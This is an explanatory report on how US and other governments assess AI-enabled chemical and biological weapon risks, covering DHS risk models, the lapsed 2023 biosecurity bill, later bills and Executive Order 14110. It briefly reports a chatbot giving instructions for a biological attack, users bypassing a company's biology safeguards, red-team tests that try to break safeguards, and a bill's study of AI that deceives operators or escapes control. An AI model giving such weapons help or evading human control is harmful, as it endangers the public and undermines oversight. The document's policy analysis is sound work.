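# Government risk assessments of AI-enabled chemical and biological threats in the United States and abroad

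## What governments are asked to assess

A risk assessment of AI-enabled chemical and biological threats is a structured judgement of how far artificial intelligence changes the danger that someone will make or use a chemical or biological weapon. It covers how likely an attack is, how bad it would be and what drives both. Several governments now make or commission these assessments. In the United States, a bill in Congress would have given the job to one health agency. Other governments rely on written threat assessments, tests of AI models by state institutes and legal duties for AI companies. Officials usually group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

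The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the same activities for chemical weapons, as well as their use, and requires members to destroy their stocks. The treaties have not removed the danger. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) cites a religious group's food poisoning attack in the United States in 1984, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attempts to spread anthrax in Japan in 1993 and the American anthrax letters of 2001. It also cites the US government's judgement that North Korea and Russia maintain active biological weapons programmes.

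### Two ways in which AI could help

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, could help someone who lacks knowledge or skill. It can explain technical literature, combine scattered information and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the ability a person gains beyond what other available means, such as a search engine, would provide. Some have begun to measure it in laboratories.

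Biological AI tools and chemical design models are trained on biological or chemical data and propose new protein or DNA sequences, or new molecules. This is useful to drug developers, but the worry is that the same tools could propose something harmful, as a drug-discovery model did in an experiment for a Swiss government laboratory's conference. A design is only a prediction, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress, notes that an AI-generated sequence may not be viable and that somebody has to synthesise and test it to learn whether it has practical use.

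Assessors therefore need a different comparison for each kind of tool. For a chatbot, the natural test compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and novices are the people of most interest. The user of a design tool is more likely to be a competent scientist already, so the test should measure how much work the tool saves. Biological engineers work in cycles of designing a variant, building it, testing it and learning from the result. Walsh argues that risk analysts need to know how many fewer cycles a team needs with AI than without, and that they could not learn this from the research available in early 2024. He gives the example of a machine-learning method that produced a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one. The team had spent more than twelve months developing the method and could have run more traditional cycles in that time. The version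 that did best on one task also did worst on a second, very similar task.

Design tools are also hard to test, because finding out whether one can design a worse pathogen would require making the pathogen, and a small laboratory mistake could then cause large-scale harm. Walsh holds that nobody should do this merely to inform a risk assessment, even if the risk then can't be quantified. He also doubts that specialists would agree on harmless substitutes for such a test. Evidence about design tools is therefore likely to remain more indirect than evidence about chatbots.

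A single AI system can provide both kinds of help. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation, and science-focused chatbots that could propose their own experiments. A chatbot that plans work for such a laboratory supplies both advice and designs, so an assessor who tests only one will miss part of what the chatbot can do.

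### Why chemical and biological weapons differ

A chemical weapon does harm roughly in proportion to the quantity an attacker makes and delivers. Mass casualties take a lot of material, and authorities can watch for bulk purchases of the ingredients. Living agents multiply, and some spread from person to person while others, such as anthrax, do not, so the word "biological" covers a very wide range of possible harm. Officials focus mainly on the upper end of that range. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, warned that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties, far more than it expected from chemical attacks or even nuclear terrorism. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), an article by five of the committee's members, opens with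 that passage.

Governments can also intervene at different points for chemical and biological weapons. In biology, one such point is the order for synthetic DNA. A White House policy summarised by the Congressional Research Service requires recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. These differences make it unsafe to apply findings about one type of weapon to the other. Good advice from a chatbot does not supply bulk chemicals, and a study of novices growing microbes provides little evidence about chemical synthesis.

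### How governments assessed these threats before AI

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defines risk as the potential for a bad outcome, as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat is a person, action or event that could cause harm. Vulnerability is whatever leaves a target open to that harm, and consequence is the effect of the event. These definitions appear in *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In symbols, R = f(T, V, C), which in its simplest form is R = T × V × C.

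The formula works best for hazards such as floods. T is the yearly chance that a river reaches a given flow, V is the chance that the levee fails at that flow, and C is the damage if it does. Engineers can estimate all three from records and physics, then check their estimates against later floods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models for natural hazards as near the state of the art. The council noted that even in such mature work, an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten is not unusual.

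A 2004 presidential directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years, and later directives extended the work to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2011, according to GAO, DHS had issued seven classified terrorism risk assessments: three on biological weapons, two on chemical weapons and two on all four kinds combined.

The biological assessment of 2006 set the pattern. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, explains how it worked. The model covered 28 agents and used an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways an attack could unfold, for each one. The tree had 17 stages, from how often terrorists start an attempt to how the authorities respond. Experts supplied a range of probabilities for every branch. Each agent required at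 least 5,448 probabilities, and the tree had, in theory, up to 350 million paths. A computer drew values from the experts' ranges 500 times and combined the probability of each path with the deaths it would cause. The analysts then divided the results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one.

That last step left only a ranking of the agents, so a reader could not recover the model's estimate of expected deaths from each one. The committee thought this made the results useless for deciding how to manage the risk.

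The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review requested by DHS, also identified mathematical and statistical mistakes, needless complexity and far more detail than the data could support. Its central criticism was that the model treated a terrorist's decisions as random events, as an engineer treats earthquakes or reactor faults. Parnell and colleagues used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Experts using this method would have assigned a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center and another to the choice of aircraft. Multiplying the two would have produced a tiny number, making the risk look insignificant.

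The analogy alone proves less than intended, because the expected toll of a truly improbable event is small. A better argument is that threat, vulnerability and consequences depend on one another. Terrorists look for targets where defences are weak and the damage would be great, so the probability of an attack rises with vulnerability and consequences, and shifts again when the defender reinforces a target. The National Research Council therefore rejected R = T × V × C as a way to calculate terrorism risk in 2010, but kept R = f(T, V, C) as a way to organise information. Specialists still disagreed about the remedy. Some defended probabilities for narrowly defined scenarios. Others wanted to use game theory to work out the attacker's best move instead of asking experts to guess it, but nobody had yet made fully game-theoretic methods work on problems of realistic complexity.

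The 2008 committee advised against basing any decision on the model until DHS had corrected it. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Two years later the National Research Council called the response incremental and asked for much deeper change. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, criticized the department for focusing on what attackers might be capable of and paying little attention to what was known about their intentions.

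### What AI changes in the sum

That complaint matters more now, because most of the new evidence about AI concerns capability. A small calculation shows how far such evidence reaches. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that ten groups per decade attempt an attack, that each has a 1 per cent chance of success and that a success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths per decade. (The chance of success here combines the attackers' ability with the weakness of the defences.)

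| Invented case | Attempts per decade | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI doubles the chance, and more groups try | 15 | 2% | 1,000 | 300 |
| AI doubles the chance, and faster treatment halves the deaths | 10 | 2% | 500 | 100 |

If AI doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, the expected toll doubles. But an experiment showing that the chance of success doubles would settle only that column of the table. The result would be consistent with all three AI cases, including the one in which the toll does not change. The experiment also would not establish the toll without AI. If that toll were one death per decade, doubling it would add one more death per decade.

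American officials argued about this distinction before they had to consider AI. Besides its terrorism risk assessments, DHS wrote material threat assessments, which estimate how many people a plausible attack with a given agent would expose. When GAO counted these as risk assessments in 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services objected that they assessed only threat, because they did not estimate the probability that anyone would use the agent. GAO continued to count them as risk assessments. A test in which an AI model answers difficult virology questions also does not estimate the probability that anyone would use a biological agent.

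The chance of success itself depends on several steps. Walsh lists six: forming the intent, planning, obtaining biological data, making the agent, testing it and releasing it. By his rough ratings, which he warns are not authoritative, the first three are already easy and most attempts would fail at making or testing the agent. The effect of an AI system therefore depends partly on which step it helps with. Suppose the invented 1 per cent chance of success is the product of an 80 per cent chance of planning well, a 5 per cent chance of making the agent and a 25 per cent chance of releasing it. An AI system that made planning perfect would raise the expected toll from 100 deaths to 125, while one that doubled the chance of making the agent would raise it to 200.

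Walsh wanted to find out whether a formula of this kind could serve the assessment President Biden ordered in 2023. He treats risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and pairs every scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. AI raises the risk when either the probability or the consequence goes up and the other does not fall by as much. The scheme is clear, but he found it hard to apply. The data for the separate steps do not exist, so experts have to guess, and it is hard for new studies to keep pace with the technology. Probability and consequence are also linked. A more dangerous strain may be harder to obtain, which lowers the probability, and a more severe outbreak may bring a stronger public health response, which limits the consequence.

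For simplicity he assumes that AI does not change the consequence, since nobody had shown that AI could reach designs that enough rounds of ordinary engineering could not. That was a fair reading of the evidence in early 2024, though later work could overturn the assumption. He advises governments to accept relative and qualitative answers and not to expect a figure for total risk. Assessors can rank dangerous capabilities by how much more worrying AI makes them, based on how usable the technology is, how well the result would serve as a weapon, what an attacker would need and how well others could limit the damage.

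### Six questions for comparing frameworks

Governments have responded to the demand for AI assessments with very different kinds of documents, from statutes to laboratory test reports. Readers can compare them by asking six questions about each, and the older DHS assessments show why each question matters.

1. Who must assess, and what compels them? An act of 2004 required the material threat assessments, while the terrorism risk assessments rested on presidential directives. GAO found that DHS had no written procedures for either and that cooperation between agencies depended on personal relationships.

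2. Which weapons are in scope? DHS assessed chemical and biological weapons separately before it combined them. A document that covers "CBRN" in its title may contain little about chemistry.

3. Which AI systems are in scope? The choice lies between general-purpose models, specialised design tools or both. Some frameworks cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, varies as well.

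4. How often must the assessor repeat the work? DHS updated its terrorism assessments every two years and in 2011 planned to move to every four. Pathogens change slowly enough for that. AI models do not.

5. What access does the assessor have, and who may read the result? DHS could draw on intelligence, but it classified its reports, and the National Research Council counted security restrictions among the reasons why outsiders could not check them. Anyone who assesses AI also needs access to the models, which private companies mostly hold.

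6. What follows from a finding? GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. They had directly informed 2 of the department's 12 response plans. For another seven, officials said that the assessments had provided background, which GAO could not verify. The planners made no use of them in the remaining three, and for two of those plans officials told GAO that they had not known the assessments existed. DHS agreed to write guidance on when its staff should use them, put the work on indefinite hold, and had still not produced it in 2016, when GAO closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

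## The risk assessment that Congress proposed to require

In July 2023 members of both major American parties introduced a bill that would have made one official responsible for assessing whether AI can help to create chemical and biological weapons. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) in the House of Representatives on 18 July as H.R. 4704. Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in the Senate the next day as S. 2399. Neither chamber voted on it. The bill's one operative section has fewer than 150 words, so much of its meaning depends on individual phrases.

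### The duty

The bill would have added a subsection to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, the main federal statute on public health. That section creates the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Assistant Secretary advises the HHS Secretary on health emergencies and oversees the development and purchase of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs against biological or chemical agents. The Assistant Secretary could therefore act on the assessment's findings. For example, a warning about one family of viruses could guide which countermeasures the government develops and stocks. However, the statute does not ensure expertise in AI. It directs the Assistant Secretary to draw on experience in emergency preparedness, biodefence, countermeasures and "other relevant topics", but does not mention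 computing.

The whole obligation is one sentence: the Assistant Secretary "shall conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities to address whether" advances in AI can be used "intentionally or unintentionally to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons".

That sentence first ties the new work to an existing duty in subsection (b)(4)(I). As the *Public Health Service Act* stood in November 2025, this subsection, headed "threat awareness", required the Assistant Secretary to work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Director of National Intelligence, the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense and the president's national security adviser to "maintain a current assessment of national security threats" that could cause a public health emergency. Health officials could therefore have assessed AI without a new law,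 and arguably had to if they thought it a threat of that kind. The bill would have required them to include AI. It would also have placed the assessment in a process that includes the intelligence agencies, which know more than any laboratory about who might attempt an attack.

The phrase "whether [AI] can be used" concerns capability, which is only one part of risk, and an official reading it literally could have answered with just "yes". The sponsors seem to have believed that evidence for that answer already existed. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, the announcement from Senator Budd's office, cites a study in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which AI designed highly toxic compounds. It also cites an exercise by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as evidence that chatbots can help untrained people develop dangerous viruses.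 If this evidence settled whether AI can be used, the useful part of the mandate was the term "risk assessments", which the bill does not define and which an agency could have read as a call to estimate likelihood and severity too.

The same clause calls for both assessments and initiatives to address whether AI helps someone to build a weapon. An assessment can do this, but an "initiative" hardly can unless it is itself research. Read literally, the clause would have required the Assistant Secretary only to find out whether the danger exists. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), instead says that the agency would assess the risks and then "address these risks", which would have required the Assistant Secretary to act on them.

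The bill mentions open-source models and large language models only as examples of "technical advancements in artificial intelligence", so the assessment would also have covered specialised tools for designing proteins or molecules. The words "intentionally or unintentionally" extend it to accidents, such as a drug company's software proposing a dangerous compound that nobody wanted, or an automated laboratory making a microbe more harmful by mistake.

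The wording is less clear about weapons. If "novel" applies only to pathogens, the assessment covers every biological and chemical weapon. If it applies to the whole list, the assessment would not cover an AI model that helped someone grow anthrax or make a known nerve agent. That would exclude much of what worries people about chatbots, because a novice with a chatbot is more likely to attempt an agent that the literature already describes. The first reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, since Budd spoke of biological and chemical weapons without limiting himself to new ones. The list is loosely drafted in any case, because it names viruses separately from pathogens even though viruses that cause disease are pathogens.

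"Develop" is also a narrow verb. Of the six steps in Walsh's account of a biological attack, it plainly covers making and testing the agent. On a strict reading, it would not cover help from an AI system that was limited to choosing a target or releasing the agent.

### What the bill only permits

After setting out what is required, the bill lists activities that the Assistant Secretary's initiatives "may include". One is regular monitoring of, and research into, "global biological catastrophic risks", meaning cases in which a biological agent could cause sudden and extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or global security. This item goes beyond AI, since it would cover a pandemic with no connection to computers. The list has no equivalent for chemical disasters, although the compulsory assessment covers chemical weapons.

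The other permitted activity is to include a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, which HHS must send to the relevant committees of Congress every four years, beginning in 2018. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the next edition due would have been the 2026 one, and readers who relied on the Strategy would have waited until 2030 for an update.

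Because the list is optional, the bill would not have guaranteed that anyone outside the executive branch saw the result. An Assistant Secretary could have complied in full by writing a classified assessment and sharing it with the intelligence agencies. Budd's office announced that the Assistant Secretary would "report to Congress", and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the summary in the Strategy as a requirement in its entry for the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. The bill's text contains neither duty.

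### What the text leaves out

The bill sets no deadline or interval for the assessment. The House version titles the clause "Regular assessment of emerging risks" and the Senate draft omits the word "regular", but both impose the same duty. The existing obligation to keep a "current" assessment helps a little, since an account of AI written in 2023 would hardly count as current in 2026. But without a date, it would have been hard to show at any given moment that the Assistant Secretary had failed to comply.

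The bill would not have required developers to give officials access to unreleased AI models, share test results or answer questions. The Assistant Secretary would have depended on published research, intelligence and companies' voluntary cooperation. Officials could have downloaded and tested open-weight models themselves if they had enough staff with the right skills, but the bill authorised no money.

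The proposed law did not tie any particular finding to a specific response. If the assessment had concluded that a model could help a novice build a weapon, the law would not have required a warning to the company or a limit on the model's release. Only a vague duty to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" would have connected the finding to a response. Planners made little use of the Department of Homeland Security's assessments, which suggests that this connection needs to be firmer.

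The bill's sparse text had some advantages. A health official doesn't need power over AI companies to advise on vaccines, and a detailed testing regime drafted in July 2023 would soon have been out of date. General wording can cover kinds of AI that didn't yet exist. A statute also stays in force when the president changes, while an executive order may not. However, these advantages would have done more to ensure that an assessment took place than to ensure that it was good. A short review of published studies, repeated whenever the Assistant Secretary thought fit, would probably have satisfied the law.

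### How the bill lapsed, and the larger law it might have joined

The House sent its version to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and the last action listed by the legislation tracker LegiScan (2023) is referral to the Subcommittee on Health on 21 July 2023. In the Senate, according to ProPublica (2023), the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced and got no further. The bill had limited bipartisan support, with three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors in the House, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2023). It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, because bills do not carry over from one two-year Congress to the next.

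A short health security bill is more likely to pass as part of a larger one, and a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA) was a suitable choice. PAHPA authorises many of the government's health emergency programmes and created the requirement for the National Health Security Strategy. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019. *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), a Congressional Research Service overview, notes that many of its provisions expired in September 2023 or earlier, just as members were writing their first bills on AI and biology.

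The Senate's renewal bill, S. 2333, addressed AI differently. *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407* (2023) would have given HHS 45 days to seek a contract with the National Academies, which would then have had two years to study how the use or misuse of AI could weaken health security. The study would have had to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including AI's role in protecting against them, as well as set out federal offices' responsibilities, identify gaps and make recommendations. Within a year of the study, HHS would have had to tell Congress what it had done to reduce and monitor the risks.

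Section 407 would have supplied much of what the risk assessment bill lacked: an outside assessor (the Academies), a deadline, named recipients in Congress and a follow-up. This made it stronger on accountability, but it offered less continuity because it called for only one study. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2023, the study would have been due in early 2026 and the department's response a year later. Neither proposal would have given the assessor a right to examine models.

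Congress did not pass the proposal. The Senate committee reported an amended S. 2333 in September 2023, but members disagreed about what a PAHPA renewal should contain. House Republican leaders on the issue, for instance, considered medicine shortages outside its scope, while the Senate bill devoted a title to them. According to Reiling (2026), who follows the law for the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group, House Republicans and Democrats then introduced separate proposals. A bipartisan health package that included PAHPA gained support in late 2024 but then collapsed.

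The study of AI seems to have been dropped by December 2024. A section-by-section summary of that month's package, published by NAACOS (2024), an association of health care organisations, lists no provision on AI under the preparedness title. The nearest item would have updated the National Health Security Strategy to take more account of cybersecurity, natural disasters and places where infections spread easily. The preparedness title came back in 2025 with the same list of provisions, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Bipartisan Health Care Act Section by Section* (2025) shows. Renewing PAHPA on those terms would have kept the office that the 2023 bill relied on without requiring it to study AI.

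Representatives Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then took up the renewal and asked interested groups for proposals. Trahan's office announced their bill in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) on 24 November 2026, about six weeks before the 119th Congress ended.

### The companion bill on strategy

Budd and Markey had introduced a second bill in July 2023, on what the health department should do about the threat. It lapsed too, but they reintroduced it on 10 February 2025 as S. 501, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025). The senators' statement, which NC Political News reprinted in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, covers only this bill. It cites a new reason for concern, a *Wall Street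 Journal* report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack.

S. 501 is the more demanding of the two bills. The Secretary of HHS would have 180 days to send Congress a strategy for addressing AI misuse that threatens the nation's health security. The Secretary would have to consult AI experts and companies that develop countermeasures. The strategy would state the department's responsibilities, set goals with measures of success, identify gaps in public health capabilities and explain how to close them. It would also include plans to reduce the risk of AI being used to develop biological weapons or to design viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The committees would receive the strategy in a form that protects national security, which allows for a classified version.

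The bill is narrower than its companion. The bill's central duty covers "misuse", which excludes accidents by well-meaning scientists. The bill also does not name chemical weapons, although the sponsors' statement describes it as concerned with "biological or chemical weapons". The assessment would cover chemical threats only if the Secretary chose to add them under a clause for other risks.

A strategy also depends on some view of how large the danger is, and S. 501 does not require anyone to assess that. The two bills of 2023 would have complemented each other if the assessment had come first, but they did not ensure that order. The strategy was due 180 days after enactment and the assessment had no due date, so the strategy could have reached Congress first. With only the strategy bill reintroduced, HHS would have to choose its goals and measures of success using whatever evidence it had.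 S. 501 may not become law soon, as LegiList (2025), another bill tracker, shows no action after the bill's referral to the Senate health committee on the day of introduction.

### What an enacted mandate produces

Congress has passed one related mandate. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, part of that year's defence authorisation law, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could set back human civilisation worldwide. The first report was due within a year, and a new one is due every ten years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the department and published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, after the deadline. The report covers artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

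The 2022 law shows that a deadline and a named recipient can get a public document written, even if late. It also shows how much depends on the scope that Congress chooses. The RAND report covers AI as one of six hazards, along with volcanoes, and does not include chemical weapons among them. A ten-year interval between assessments makes sense for asteroids, whose frequency does not change, but is far too long for AI. The 2023 bill would have had officials who buy countermeasures answer a much more specific question, but it lacked the deadline and named recipient that led to a report under the 2022 law.

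### The law in late 2026

Without a mandate like the one from 2023, no single body of law clearly covers AI. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that no single federal statute governs biosafety and biosecurity. Enforceable penalties exist mainly in the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only listed agents and toxins. Other laboratory oversight relies on a mix of statutes, official guidance and self-regulation. Congress has passed no law granting broad powers to regulate AI.

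Recent White House policies mostly do not cover AI developers. A July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when scientists plan to create or modify a computer-designed agent, if the work meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including writing software that could design new agents, unless a "country of concern" or a similar entity takes part. The policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, published in November, does not necessarily impose duties on the makers of design tools.

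Officials therefore learn about some of the risk only when companies choose to report it. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that people had used its models in ways that bypassed safeguards on biology, including some meant to block users from certain regions. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. Such a case fits the 2023 bill's phrase "intentionally or unintentionally" well, but no federal statute requires a health official to assess it.

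### Later bills

Members of the 119th Congress have proposed several other ways to fill the gap. They differ most in who would have to do something.

| Bill | Who would have to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Department of Energy and AI developers | The department tests advanced AI systems, and developers must take part |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, February 2026 | The White House | Assess federal biosecurity oversight within 90 days |
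| S. 3952 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set standards and build evaluation tools for AI |
| S. 4363 | Authors of the next biodefence threat assessment | Include the risks of engineering biology |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | AI developers, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency | Review powerful models before release |

S. 4363 is the most similar to the 2023 bill, because it would add a new subject to an existing government assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service, that subject is engineering biology, the systematic redesign of living cells, and the assessors would also consider how to modernise the laws and programmes that govern it. AI would be included as one of the field's tools. S. 3952 focuses on AI itself. Besides standards and tests, it contains proposals to guard against the unintended use of AI to develop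 chemical, biological, radiological and other threats.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), would require an assessment of the government itself, covering which office is responsible for what, whether the rules work, and where money or skills are lacking. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome this on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, but call 90 days ambitious for a review of so many agencies. They point out that the government tightened its rules after the anthrax letters of 2001 but rarely evaluated them, and that in some cases the new rules would not have prevented the incident that prompted them. Their criticism applies to AI too, because an accurate assessment of what a model can do has little value if nobody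 knows which office should respond.

The two bills that place duties on developers would give the assessor access to the models, the most important thing missing from the 2023 text. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and "deploy" includes releasing an open-source model. The department would run classified tests, including attempts by skilled teams to break a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360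 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update the plan every year until the programme ended after seven years.

S. 2938 would ban deployment only for developers that do not take part in the programme or supply the required information. The bill does not require a model to pass, so a company could receive a report that its model gives dangerous help with weapons and release it anyway. Congress would still get evidence, which is the programme's stated purpose. That evidence would cover much more than chemistry and biology, since the department must also study AI systems that deceive their operators or escape human control.

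Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, went further with the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on its recommendations. An executive order of June 2026 calls for agencies to arrange similar access on a voluntary basis. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances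 to replace a government review.

Under this bill, the developer may release the model if the agency misses its deadline for finishing the review. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a completed review. Even 60 days would probably suit tests with questions and simulated tasks better than trials with human participants, which require recruitment and weeks of laboratory work. Such a review can test what a model knows, but evidence of how much that knowledge helps a person in the laboratory would usually have to come from earlier research.

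These bills are at an early stage in both houses. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the American AI Security Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Any bill not enacted before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The Congressional Research Service presents the bills as options for the next Congress, but says Congress may instead continue to leave the matter to the executive branch.

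## Assessments ordered by American presidents

While the 2023 bill waited in committee, President Joe Biden ordered a similar assessment through Executive Order 14110, which did not need a vote in Congress. The order, dated 30 October 2023, covered most of federal AI policy. Its section 4.4 dealt with CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and required two assessments. The Department of Homeland Security had delivered the first by the time Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The second appeared two months after the revocation.

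### What Executive Order 14110 required

The president's 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and how AI could counter those threats. The secretary had to consult experts from the Department of Energy, AI companies, universities and independent testing organisations. The secretary's report to the president had to identify the types of AI model that might present CBRN risks and recommend how the government should regulate or oversee their training, publication and use. The order was stronger than the 2023 bill because it set a deadline and named the report's recipient.

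The second assessment covered only biology. The order gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies for a study, but set no deadline for completing it. The study was to examine how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and what dangers might follow from training AI models on biological data that the government owns or funds.

The executive order did not require either assessment to be repeated. The only recurring assessment in section 4.4 concerned the screening of synthetic DNA orders, for which the Department of Homeland Security had to design stress tests and report the results every year. The executive order also did not specify how to measure risk. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to compare biological risk with and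 without AI tools.

Section 4.2 addressed another weakness of the bill, the government's lack of information from AI companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, security measures and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The interim list of tests did not include chemical weapons. The requirement covered tests that a company had already run, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

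The duty applied to models above a certain amount of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The order set two provisional thresholds, which the Secretary of Commerce could change:

- 10²⁶ operations for any model
- 10²³ operations for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data

The second threshold was a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models usually take far less computing than large chatbots, so most of them would have fallen outside the rule if it had set a single threshold. The order also required owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with that capacity would need about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold and less than 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

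Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, though it is easy to count. A small model trained on well-chosen data may be more worrying than a large one trained on harmless proteins. The order also set no lower reporting threshold for chemistry models. The developer of a model that designed toxic molecules would not have had to report anything until training reached 10²⁶ operations, unless the model was trained mainly on biological sequences.

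### The Homeland Security report

The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, about when it was due, and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and had then circulated their findings repeatedly among federal agencies. This method collected expert judgement, so the findings were limited by what the people consulted knew or were willing to share.

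Although the order named all four kinds of weapon, the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan said that AI had advanced further in those two fields and that some models had already been trained on chemical and biological information. The Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. Callahan added that open-weight models had not been a focus because she was more concerned with a model's training data than with how its developer released it. That choice is questionable because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. The order mentioned this danger when it directed the Commerce Department to study such models.

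The office's main conclusion was that AI would lower the barriers to entry for everyone who works with chemistry and biology, including people who mean harm. According to the report, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". Callahan told the Washington AI Network that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and that the work had left her less worried.

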